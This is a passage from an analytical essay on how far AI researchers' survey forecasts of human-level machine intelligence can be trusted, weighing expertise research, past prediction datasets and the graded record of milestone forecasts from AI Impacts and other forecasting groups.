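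A wide spread doesn't make the average any better either. If the guesses were 5, 15 and 100 years, their average would still be 40, just as it would if all three people guessed 40. The average is 20 years wrong in every case, and only the individual errors change. Someone who knows only how much the respondents disagree cannot work out how far the average is from the truth.

AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than dates, but the identity also holds for probabilities. Ana's curve gives HLMI a 75% chance of arriving within 20 years, Ben's gives 37% and Carla's 16%, for an average of 43%. If HLMI does arrive by then, the right answer is 100%, and the mean of their squared errors is about 0.39. Subtracting the variance of their answers, 0.06, gives a squared error of 0.33 for the average, which is slightly better than the typical respondent's.

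### Why the answers differ so much

The spread could be read to mean that most respondents are far wrong. Grace and colleagues partly agree, since when people give very different answers, only so many of them can be close to the truth. If the logarithms of the HLMI answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, the wait until the 50% date will be less than half or more than twice the true wait for about half of the respondents, even if HLMI arrives exactly at the median answer, 20 years after the survey.

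The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because a 50% date is the year by which a respondent thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived, not a prediction that it will arrive in that year. Carla's 50% date is 80 years away, but she gives a 16% chance to the next 20 years, so an early arrival would surprise her without proving her wrong. But if someone answers 0% or 100%, the opposite outcome would prove them wrong. At least 15% of those asked gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073, more than a quarter said 100%. Answers like these are the best evidence that many individuals are overconfident.

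A more hopeful reading is that the average is more informative than any one researcher's answer. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings, but they leave open whether that applies here. Different groups of researchers gave similar averages, which fits this reading because random errors should cancel out within each group. But the averages would be just as similar if all the groups shared the same error.

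Averaging cancels errors only if some people's dates are too early and others' too late, preferably for unrelated reasons. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same products released, so their errors probably have related causes. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, up to October 2026, and found that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) had all underestimated progress. Most of those forecasts covered a year or two, so they don't settle whether 2047 is too late, but they are a reason not to assume that the errors cancel.

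It is also possible that respondents are answering different questions. The gap between HLMI and FAOL and the effect of the answer format both support this. The two camps on FAOL might differ over whether to take "all occupations" literally, but they might equally disagree about AI. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

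If vague wording caused most of the spread, a more concrete question should reduce it. AI Impacts asked about retail salespeople in the same format and over the same 20 years as HLMI. The middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75% for HLMI and from 10% to 98% for retail salespeople. The second range is wider, even though the job is familiar and the question has no "every task" to misread. Some of the extra width is because the median answer, 50%, leaves room to differ in both directions. Even so, the clearer question does not seem to have reduced the disagreement.

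Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is real. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, definitions explain some of it, but people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The review attributes this to disputes about whether current methods can lead to human-level AI, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly its abilities would grow. The first and third disputes should affect HLMI dates, but the second should not, since the survey asks about feasibility and not adoption.

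Interviews show similar disagreement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself, but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. Because the sample was only 25 people, chosen for their prominence, the interviews cannot show how common each view is. But they do show that researchers can still disagree widely about timing after discussing the same scenario at length with an interviewer who could clear up misunderstandings.

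Giving everyone the same facts helps separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about what they imply. In a small pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute described several hypothetical results from tests of how well AI can do AI research, and asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what each result would mean for the speed of progress and for society. ESPAI could do the same by giving some respondents a fixed set of future test results before asking them about HLMI. If their dates were closer together than other respondents' dates, much of the present spread would come from different expectations about the next few years of research.

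*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can apparently forecast the next year of AI about equally well and still disagree about what comes after it. If so, the average of 1,714 answers about HLMI is more like a compromise between a few theories of how AI will develop than an average of 1,714 measurements, and the date depends on how many researchers hold each theory.

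## Whether AI researchers are experts at forecasting AI

Grace and colleagues concede that the people they survey are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and that they may lack general forecasting skill and may not know much about the non-technical influences on AI. The respondents' expertise is the usual reason for quoting their dates, but someone can understand today's systems very well without knowing when better ones will exist.

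### When experience produces good judgment

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were remarkably good. The two psychologists expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

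Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. Sick infants show early signs, and the nurses had seen enough cases to learn them. Stock traders get plenty of feedback but fail the first condition, regularity, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict its changes. Regularity doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands but get better with practice at recognising a favourable bet.

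Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Kahneman and Klein report that he found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm.

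AI researchers are probably better at predicting the results of their own experiments than at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A researcher who guesses whether an experiment will work may find out within days, and after hundreds of experiments the guesses should improve. Nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Kahneman warns that professionals in this position become overconfident, because success at short-term judgments makes them trust their long-term ones. A researcher's confidence in a date is therefore poor evidence that the date is right.

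The best-known evidence on long-term forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' predictions over many years and checked them against events. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. According to *21 Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, the experts averaged 12 years in their field but barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes the same probability. They outperformed Berkeley undergraduates but, as Kahneman and Klein note, did no better than untrained newspaper readers, so knowledge beyond a little seems to add almost nothing. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in one's own specialty made a difference.

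AI may be easier to forecast than politics. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting fails because history depends on accidents, such as whether the fertilised egg that became Hitler was male. The date when machines will be able to wire a house need not depend on anything so arbitrary.

### Applying the conditions to HLMI

The first condition, a regular environment, is partly met. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the growth of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have been fairly regular. Respondents to the HLMI question are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which removes some of the political uncertainty. But forecasters can derive a date from a steady trend only if they know how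 far it must go to reach HLMI.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish two ways the remaining progress to human-level AI might be made. One is "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, which people are reasonably good at predicting. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. The other is "insight", a new idea that opens up the field. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved, and Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. Brune and van Erven list the hypothesis among the problems that mathematicians resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI, which someone making an estimate in 2012 would hardly have taken into account.

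Predictions based on computing power date human-level AI to when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. They often assume that steady work, without new insight, is enough to get there. Armstrong and Sotala object that this method works only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and forecasters often haven't shown this.

The second condition, practice with prompt feedback, is almost completely unmet. Armstrong and Sotala drew on work by Shanteau and by Kahneman and Klein to list task features that help or hinder expert judgment. The right-hand column below shows how some of these features apply to HLMI.

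| Experts do better when | Dating HLMI |
|---|---|
| The task repeats | HLMI arrives once, if at all |
| Feedback is available | None on HLMI itself, some on nearer milestones |
| The thing they judge stays the same | Methods and budgets change within a few years |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | People with the same training and data disagree |
| The problem can be broken into parts | It can, but the survey asks for a single set of dates |
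| Some errors are expected | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala considered only the last feature clearly favourable. Feedback has improved somewhat since they wrote, because each year more predictions about narrow milestones can be checked. But Grace and colleagues do not describe telling respondents how accurate their earlier answers were, which respondents would need to know to learn from them.

### What earlier predictions show

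Armstrong and Sotala also examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for them from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common.

The paper is best known for comparing experts with non-experts. It reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two distributions looked almost identical. They also resembled the distribution of the 15 predictions that had already failed, although that group favours short waits because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

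The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that it came from misreading a spreadsheet, and that Armstrong and Sotala agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains what seems to have happened. The dataset had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the entries, but no column for whether the person was an expert. An AI researcher who used a model went into the non-expert group, while a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could go into the expert group. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups.

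Armstrong then compared predictions made by different kinds of people. "AGI researchers" here means people trying to build machines with cognitive abilities comparable to those of humans.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

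The groups differ in the corrected figures, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". Anyone who cites the 2012 paper to show that AI researchers predict like laypeople is relying on the misread column. But those figures don't show that researchers predict *better*, because human-level AI had not arrived and the predictions couldn't be checked against it. The correction also doesn't change the wide spread of dates or the theoretical case against trusting them. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise judged experts' dates for AI to be generally unreliable and found models superior to expert judgment.

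### Whether people predict AI for the end of their lives

The Maes-Garreau law is a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the person would live. In 12 of them (22%), the predicted date fell within five years of the person's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over a sixty-year range, so the result gives the theory little support.

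Age provides a second test. If the theory were true, a 30-year-old would put AI about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection with 65 predictions, finds a correlation of -0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

The 2023 survey supports the same conclusion, since time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates. The groups were small enough that the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but not the large one that the theory requires. Groups that give similar dates must also be about equally accurate, so there is no sign that a long career makes researchers better at predicting when HLMI will arrive. Tetlock found the same for political experts' forecasts.

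The median respondent who gave years put HLMI 40 years away in 2016 and 20 years away in 2023, in answer to the same question. These answers don't fit another old joke, that AI is always twenty years away.

### Knowing what is missing without knowing when

Researchers may be much better at seeing what today's systems lack than at turning that knowledge into a date. Their knowledge of what is missing is the best reason to survey them. Suppose two researchers agree that machines lack three abilities, and that each will take eight years of work. HLMI is eight years away if teams can work on all three at once, but 24 years away if each ability depends on the one before. The researchers' forecasts could therefore differ by a factor of three only because they disagree about whether the work can be done in parallel. Neither calculation works if one of the abilities needs an idea that nobody has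 had.

The defence also explains why the answer format can double the predicted number of years until human-level AI. Asking for probabilities instead of years may change only how people convert their views about what is missing into numbers. Tetlock similarly considers political experts poor forecasters but very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures.

That argument is less convincing if the ability to judge how long a problem will take tends to go with the ability to judge how hard it is, which seems likely. Someone who gets the time wrong has often misjudged the difficulty. Some evidence also suggests that researchers were wrong about which problems were hard. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which they put even further away than HLMI. AI solved one within three years.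 Mathematics was among the last things they expected AI to manage, so their dates being too late across the board can't fully explain the error.

### What a survey would have to ask

To collect what researchers know about missing abilities, a survey would have to ask about them before it mentioned dates. Respondents could list the abilities that HLMI requires and current systems lack. For each ability, they would say whether more computing power, data and engineering would probably be enough to achieve it, or whether it needs a new idea. They would also say which abilities depend on which others, and name a test for each that a machine could pass only if it had that ability. Without the tests, nobody could later check whether the list was right.

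AI Impacts asks researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas have covered during their careers. This question comes closest to drawing on their expertise, because it concerns work they know well. But two researchers can both answer 40% and have entirely different obstacles in mind.

Someone else could then turn the lists into dates with a model whose assumptions are written down. Other fields provide good evidence for dividing the work this way. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. But they add that a formula needs a body of similar cases, and there are no past arrivals of HLMI to fit one to. A model would make the assumptions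 easier to criticise, but it might not be more accurate.

The lists would also test the defence. If researchers who gave very different dates named mostly the same missing abilities, they would seem to share knowledge that their dates don't show. If their lists differed as much as their dates, they would have little shared knowledge. Agreement would not prove them right, since the whole field could be wrong in the same way, but within a few years results on the tests they named would begin to show whether it was.

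### Whether guesses are unavoidable

Katja Grace argues that policy rests on guesses anyway, and that informed guesses are often better than unstated ones. Her argument doesn't depend on researchers being good forecasters. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she gives the example of a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully. The government is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes the guess down. Similarly, a ministry that pays for a thirty-year programme to train truck drivers is betting that machines will not take over the job soon.

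This is a good argument for asking researchers, but the fact that everybody has to guess doesn't show how much weight the researchers' answers deserve. Readers could move their own estimates part or all of the way to the survey's date, depending on how much error they think the survey has.

It is also easy to improve on a minister's unstated hunch, but other forecasters publish dates too, and the survey has to be compared with theirs. Some decisions don't need a best guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends preparing for a range of possible futures, and a plan that works whether HLMI arrives in 2030 or 2070 depends less on 2047 being right. Grace herself calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and says that it is often better to respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers.

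### Which way researchers might lean

People who believe that machines will soon match humans have a reason to go into AI, so the field may attract optimists. In AI Impacts' cleaned dataset, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups contained only 13 and 16 people. The gap could exist because optimists choose to work on AGI, or because AGI researchers know something relevant that the others don't.

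Public statements probably exaggerate AI researchers' optimism, since people with exciting predictions are more likely to announce them. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar groups, the surveys' dates were roughly a decade later. ESPAI avoids this problem by contacting everyone who published at the selected venues, but these people have all chosen to work on AI and may have been more optimistic about it to begin with.

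Differences between those who responded and those who didn't might push the date the other way. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the 2023 respondents as among those who didn't respond. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. If that scepticism extends to HLMI, more responses from industry would have made the date earlier. The effect is probably small, since Grace and colleagues found that most background characteristics were not significantly associated with respondents' answers about HLMI.

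Narrow specialisation could also make researchers too cautious. Someone who spends years on one hard problem sees all the failures in it and may not notice how quickly neighbouring fields are moving. When respondents named the jobs they expected to be automated last, the largest group was in computing and mathematics. This fits the explanation, although they may have named the work they knew best. AI Impacts asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, so it could use its existing data to compare specialists' dates for tasks in their own area with other researchers' dates for the same tasks.

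The direction of any error may depend on how far ahead people are looking. Tetlock says people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If AI researchers do the same, the 10% date of 2027 could be too early and the 50% date of 2047 too late.

Answering quickly is a problem whichever way researchers lean. The whole survey takes about a quarter of an hour, so few respondents can have spent more than a minute or two on HLMI. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when it would arrive. Answers given this quickly are mostly intuition, the kind of judgment that Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to. Numbers in the question also easily sway such answers. Kahneman and Klein describe how people give a higher average price for German cars if they are first asked whether it is above or below $100,000 than if the figure is $30,000.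 Respondents to the fixed-years format see the figures 10, 20 and 40 years, which may partly explain why its dates are later.

AI Impacts could measure the effect of haste by paying a random group of respondents to spend an hour on only the HLMI question. If their dates were systematically earlier or later than everyone else's, the published date would partly reflect how little time respondents had to think.

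## How past predictions by surveyed researchers have turned out

Nobody can check a predicted date for HLMI until HLMI arrives. But AI Impacts has also asked researchers about dozens of narrower milestones since 2016, and those that can now be checked are the only direct test of its respondents' forecasts. By 2023, the 2016 respondents looked quite accurate. The 2022 and 2024 respondents gave dates that were much too late for several things AI has since done, above all in mathematics.

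### Why the scoring is hard

AI Impacts asks researchers when a task will become feasible, but a grader can only check when somebody demonstrated it. Suppose a laboratory could have built a champion player of the video game Angry Birds in 2021 but chose not to. A researcher who predicted 2021 would be right, but a grader would mark the prediction wrong. Since a task may be demonstrated later than it becomes feasible but not before, grading by demonstration makes researchers look more optimistic than they were.

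Vague wording also makes some predictions hard to grade. One milestone is to provide phone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans", and two careful graders could disagree about whether a system has met it. Paraphrases can also change the standard. In the questionnaire that Grace and colleagues reprint, the laundry milestone is to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the survey using a list that has machines folding laundry "as well as the best humans", which is a much harder standard.

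The result also depends on which predictions people score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most publicized predictions about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one of those was right, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were all too early, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Highly publicized predictions tend to be bold, so the ledger alone is weak evidence that people in general expect too much of AI.

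AI Impacts' list avoids that problem because it has kept the same core of tasks since 2016, before anyone knew how they would turn out. But only three of the 32 tasks that Alexander graded need a body (folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running a 5-kilometre race), so the record contains very little about physical work, which HLMI and FAOL both include.

### The 2016 and 2022 rounds

For each of the 32 milestones, Alexander compared the year by which the median respondent in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of success with the year AI first succeeded, as best he could tell. Six predictions were too early, six were too late, and two were exactly right. Those two were playing poker at the level of the World Series, which AI did in 2019, and writing good high-school history essays, which it did in 2023. Events fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of only once, when AI failed to master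 Angry Birds in time. Alexander called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

This record is a little less impressive on a closer look. By the dates in Alexander's own table, at least eight predictions were too early, since AI reached three milestones up to a year late and five others were still unmet after their predicted dates. All six predictions he counts as too late were for 2026. The median respondent gave that year for 15 of the 32 milestones. It was exactly ten years after the survey, and ten years is both a round number and one of the horizons that the fixed-years format supplies. The other nine of those 15 predictions come due at the end of this month, so the 2016 round can only now be graded in full.

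The 2022 predictions look far worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median respondent predicted and none had arrived later. But none could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest predicted date was 2024, so the sizes of the errors are more informative. Respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

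Some of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts asked. Respondents in 2022 put World Series poker in 2027, eight years after a machine had beaten a former champion. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for more. The five milestones that ChatGPT met are better evidence, although they are closer to one surprise than to five, since a single product was responsible for all of them. (Alexander's tables also disagree with each other about two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video. He counts both as reached when he grades the 2016 round and as unreached when he grades the 2022 round.)

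Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, 27 of the 32 dates in Alexander's list moved later. Grace and colleagues, who count 18 tasks from 2016, report that researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. Moving a date later can be reasonable, as it was for milestones like laundry that AI had missed. But the median date moved three years later in the six years between surveys. It would not have moved if researchers had kept their earlier dates, and it would have moved six years if they had again given the same number of years from the time of the survey.

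Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. If a milestone arrives in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" will be off by one year in the 2016 survey and by five in the 2022 survey. If he is right, the 2016 round's good record and the 2022 round's bad one were both partly luck. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so in 2023.

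Researchers revised their predictions in response to ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year, which is small compared with errors of four to ten years.

### The unsolved mathematical problem

The largest miss so far is a milestone that AI Impacts added in 2023. It requires a machine to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and "solve one without more input from humans". In October 2023, respondents put this 27 years away, in 2050, later than any of the other 38 tasks. Todd reports that the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054. The two figures may come from different ways of averaging, but there is no sign that researchers were getting closer to the truth. AI Impacts subtitled the 2024 results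 "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which does not fit this milestone.

AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. People could disagree about whether these results meet the condition "without more input from humans". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which covers the Riemann proof and other results of that month, notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A strict grader could count a mathematician's suggested approach as input beyond a list of problems.

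An earlier, less famous result meets the condition better. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the result as an example of AI autonomously making a significant contribution to research mathematics. The problem had been open for 80 years, and although it is not a Millennium Prize problem, the question allowed any long-standing problem on a list.

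The definition of feasibility, however, allows an earlier date. If AI solved such problems in 2026, a well-funded laboratory may already have been less than a year from solving them in 2025. These disputes can move the date by about a year, but the median prediction was off by nearly three decades.

One such miss doesn't prove that the respondents were badly calibrated. Suppose someone who gives a 50% chance by 2054 thinks the solution is equally likely to come in any year until it does. Over the 21 months from December 2024 to September 2026, the chance is

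1 − 2^(−1.75/29) ≈ 4%

On a list of about forty tasks, even perfectly calibrated forecasters should expect one or two surprises that large. This one is harder to excuse because other forecasters, with more recent information, made a similar mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median for 2027 was only 10%, even though the question also counted substantial help, which is easier than solving a problem outright. Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7% for December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off".

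On the prediction website Metaculus, 73 forecasters together gave a 1% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before July 2025, in answer to clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. AI had solved none of them by that month, so the low probability looked right, but AI solved one fourteen months later.

### How other groups did

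Most of the other forecasts that have come due were made by people other than the researchers AI Impacts surveys, but they help show whether those researchers' errors are unusual. Many of the forecasts Todd scored came from LEAP. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people for forecasts about the coming year between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored the forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022.

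| What people forecast | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a long-unsolved mathematical problem | AI researchers | about 2054 | 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | Yes |
| The same | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | Yes |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters Todd scored | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
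| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters Todd scored | 4% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
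| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | AI Digest | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the errors were underestimates of progress. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts also gave the Olympiad medal a higher chance than the superforecasters did. Technical knowledge seems to have helped here, unlike in Tetlock's political forecasts.

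Todd's ranking is only weak evidence of who understood AI best, though. When progress is unusually fast, the people who expected the most progress will rank highest, whether or not their reasons were good. Several of the predictions that AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed came from company leaders or other famous enthusiasts. A period of slow progress would probably reverse the ranking, even if the same people still understood AI best.

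The AI Digest respondents did best on benchmarks, but a timely announcement helped them. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that people who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 passed their forecast within weeks. The nearly perfect overall forecast of 40% depended heavily on people who answered later. The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, arose partly because the organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, when a government institute had already measured 45%.

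Todd's account of his mistakes may apply to other forecasters. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Early on they tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will guess far too low. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and AI had scored 94% by September.

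AI also seems harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before, but their advantage on AI questions was about 70% of their advantage on all questions. These particular AI questions may just have been harder.

Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The AI Digest respondents expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did. The errors have mostly been about what AI can do and how much money it earns.

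### Whether to correct the arrival date

If researchers have been predicting milestones too late, a reader might shorten the researchers' predicted wait for HLMI by a similar proportion. In October 2023 the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years. Dividing those 24 years by the ratio of predicted to actual wait on past questions gives a corrected wait, and so a corrected date. The two middle rows below assume that the forecasts date from August 2025, when Todd joined LEAP.

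| Past record | Predicted wait ÷ actual wait | Corrected date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 milestones, as of 2023 | about 1 | 2047 |
| AI completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time | about 2 | 2035 |
| Todd's date for nearly solving FrontierMath | about 4 | 2029 |
| Unsolved mathematical problem | about 17 | early 2025 |

The last row can't be right, since HLMI did not arrive in early 2025. Researchers' large error about mathematics therefore does not fully carry over to HLMI. The other rows give dates from 2029 to 2047, and we can't tell from the record which milestone HLMI most resembles.

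A large correction is justified only if the milestones that have come due are a fair sample of the tasks that remain and the respondents have not already corrected for the error. The second condition is only partly met for the 2047 date. Respondents in 2023 had seen ChatGPT reach milestones before the dates predicted in 2022, and their HLMI date was thirteen years earlier than the 2022 one, perhaps as a result. Moving 2047 earlier because the 2022 respondents missed ChatGPT would count the same evidence twice. The error on mathematics is more recent, so correcting for it does not have this problem.

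People who resist a correction say that the milestones are not a fair sample. Benchmarks and mathematics are where AI has advanced fastest, partly because a computer can check the answers, while HLMI also requires machines to wire houses and look after patients. The definition makes this objection stronger than it may sound. HLMI arrives only when machines can do *every* task, so its date is the date of the slowest one:

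T(HLMI) = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

Suppose that machines will master mathematics in 10 years, office work in 15 and house wiring in 24. HLMI is then 24 years away, because it requires machines to master every task. If mathematics takes only 2 years and office work only 5, HLMI is still 24 years away. An error in the date for mathematics affects the date for HLMI only if researchers made the same error about wiring. The same applies to FAOL, which depends on the last occupation rather than the last task.

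The objection therefore holds only if the researchers' dates for the slowest tasks are about right or too early, even though their dates for other tasks were too late. A little evidence supports this. Laundry was the only physical milestone on the 2016 list due by 2023. The median respondent had expected it around 2021, and Alexander marked it unmet. The LEGO and running milestones are among those due at the end of 2026, and they would test the objection better than another dozen benchmarks would.

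The point about the slowest task is much weaker as a defence of the researchers' judgment. Mathematics looks like an easy case only in hindsight. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take longer to solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem than to do any other task on the list, including wiring a house, but AI solved one within three years. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He objects to people who now say that of course AI can do such things and name some new test instead. His complaint doesn't refute the point about the slowest task, which follows from the definition of HLMI. But anyone who makes that point should say now which task they think will be slowest and when they expect machines to manage it.

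The low correlation that Alexander found is a problem for both sides. If researchers can barely tell which milestones AI will reach first, physical work may not be what delays HLMI, and their date for the last task deserves little trust. But a task that looks trivial could also take years, as Angry Birds did. This uncertainty is a reason to widen the range of dates around 2047 as well as to move it.

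*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary work on a computer. Experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, AI succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 it succeeded at more than 70%. Progress was broad, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas, which suggests that gains on benchmarks carry over to other work. But it was slower than on FrontierMath, where the top score rose from 2% to about 40% in roughly a year.

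If these trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 AI will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks. They count work as successful if its quality is minimally sufficient, whereas HLMI requires machines to do better than people at lower cost. Their tasks also exclude physical work.

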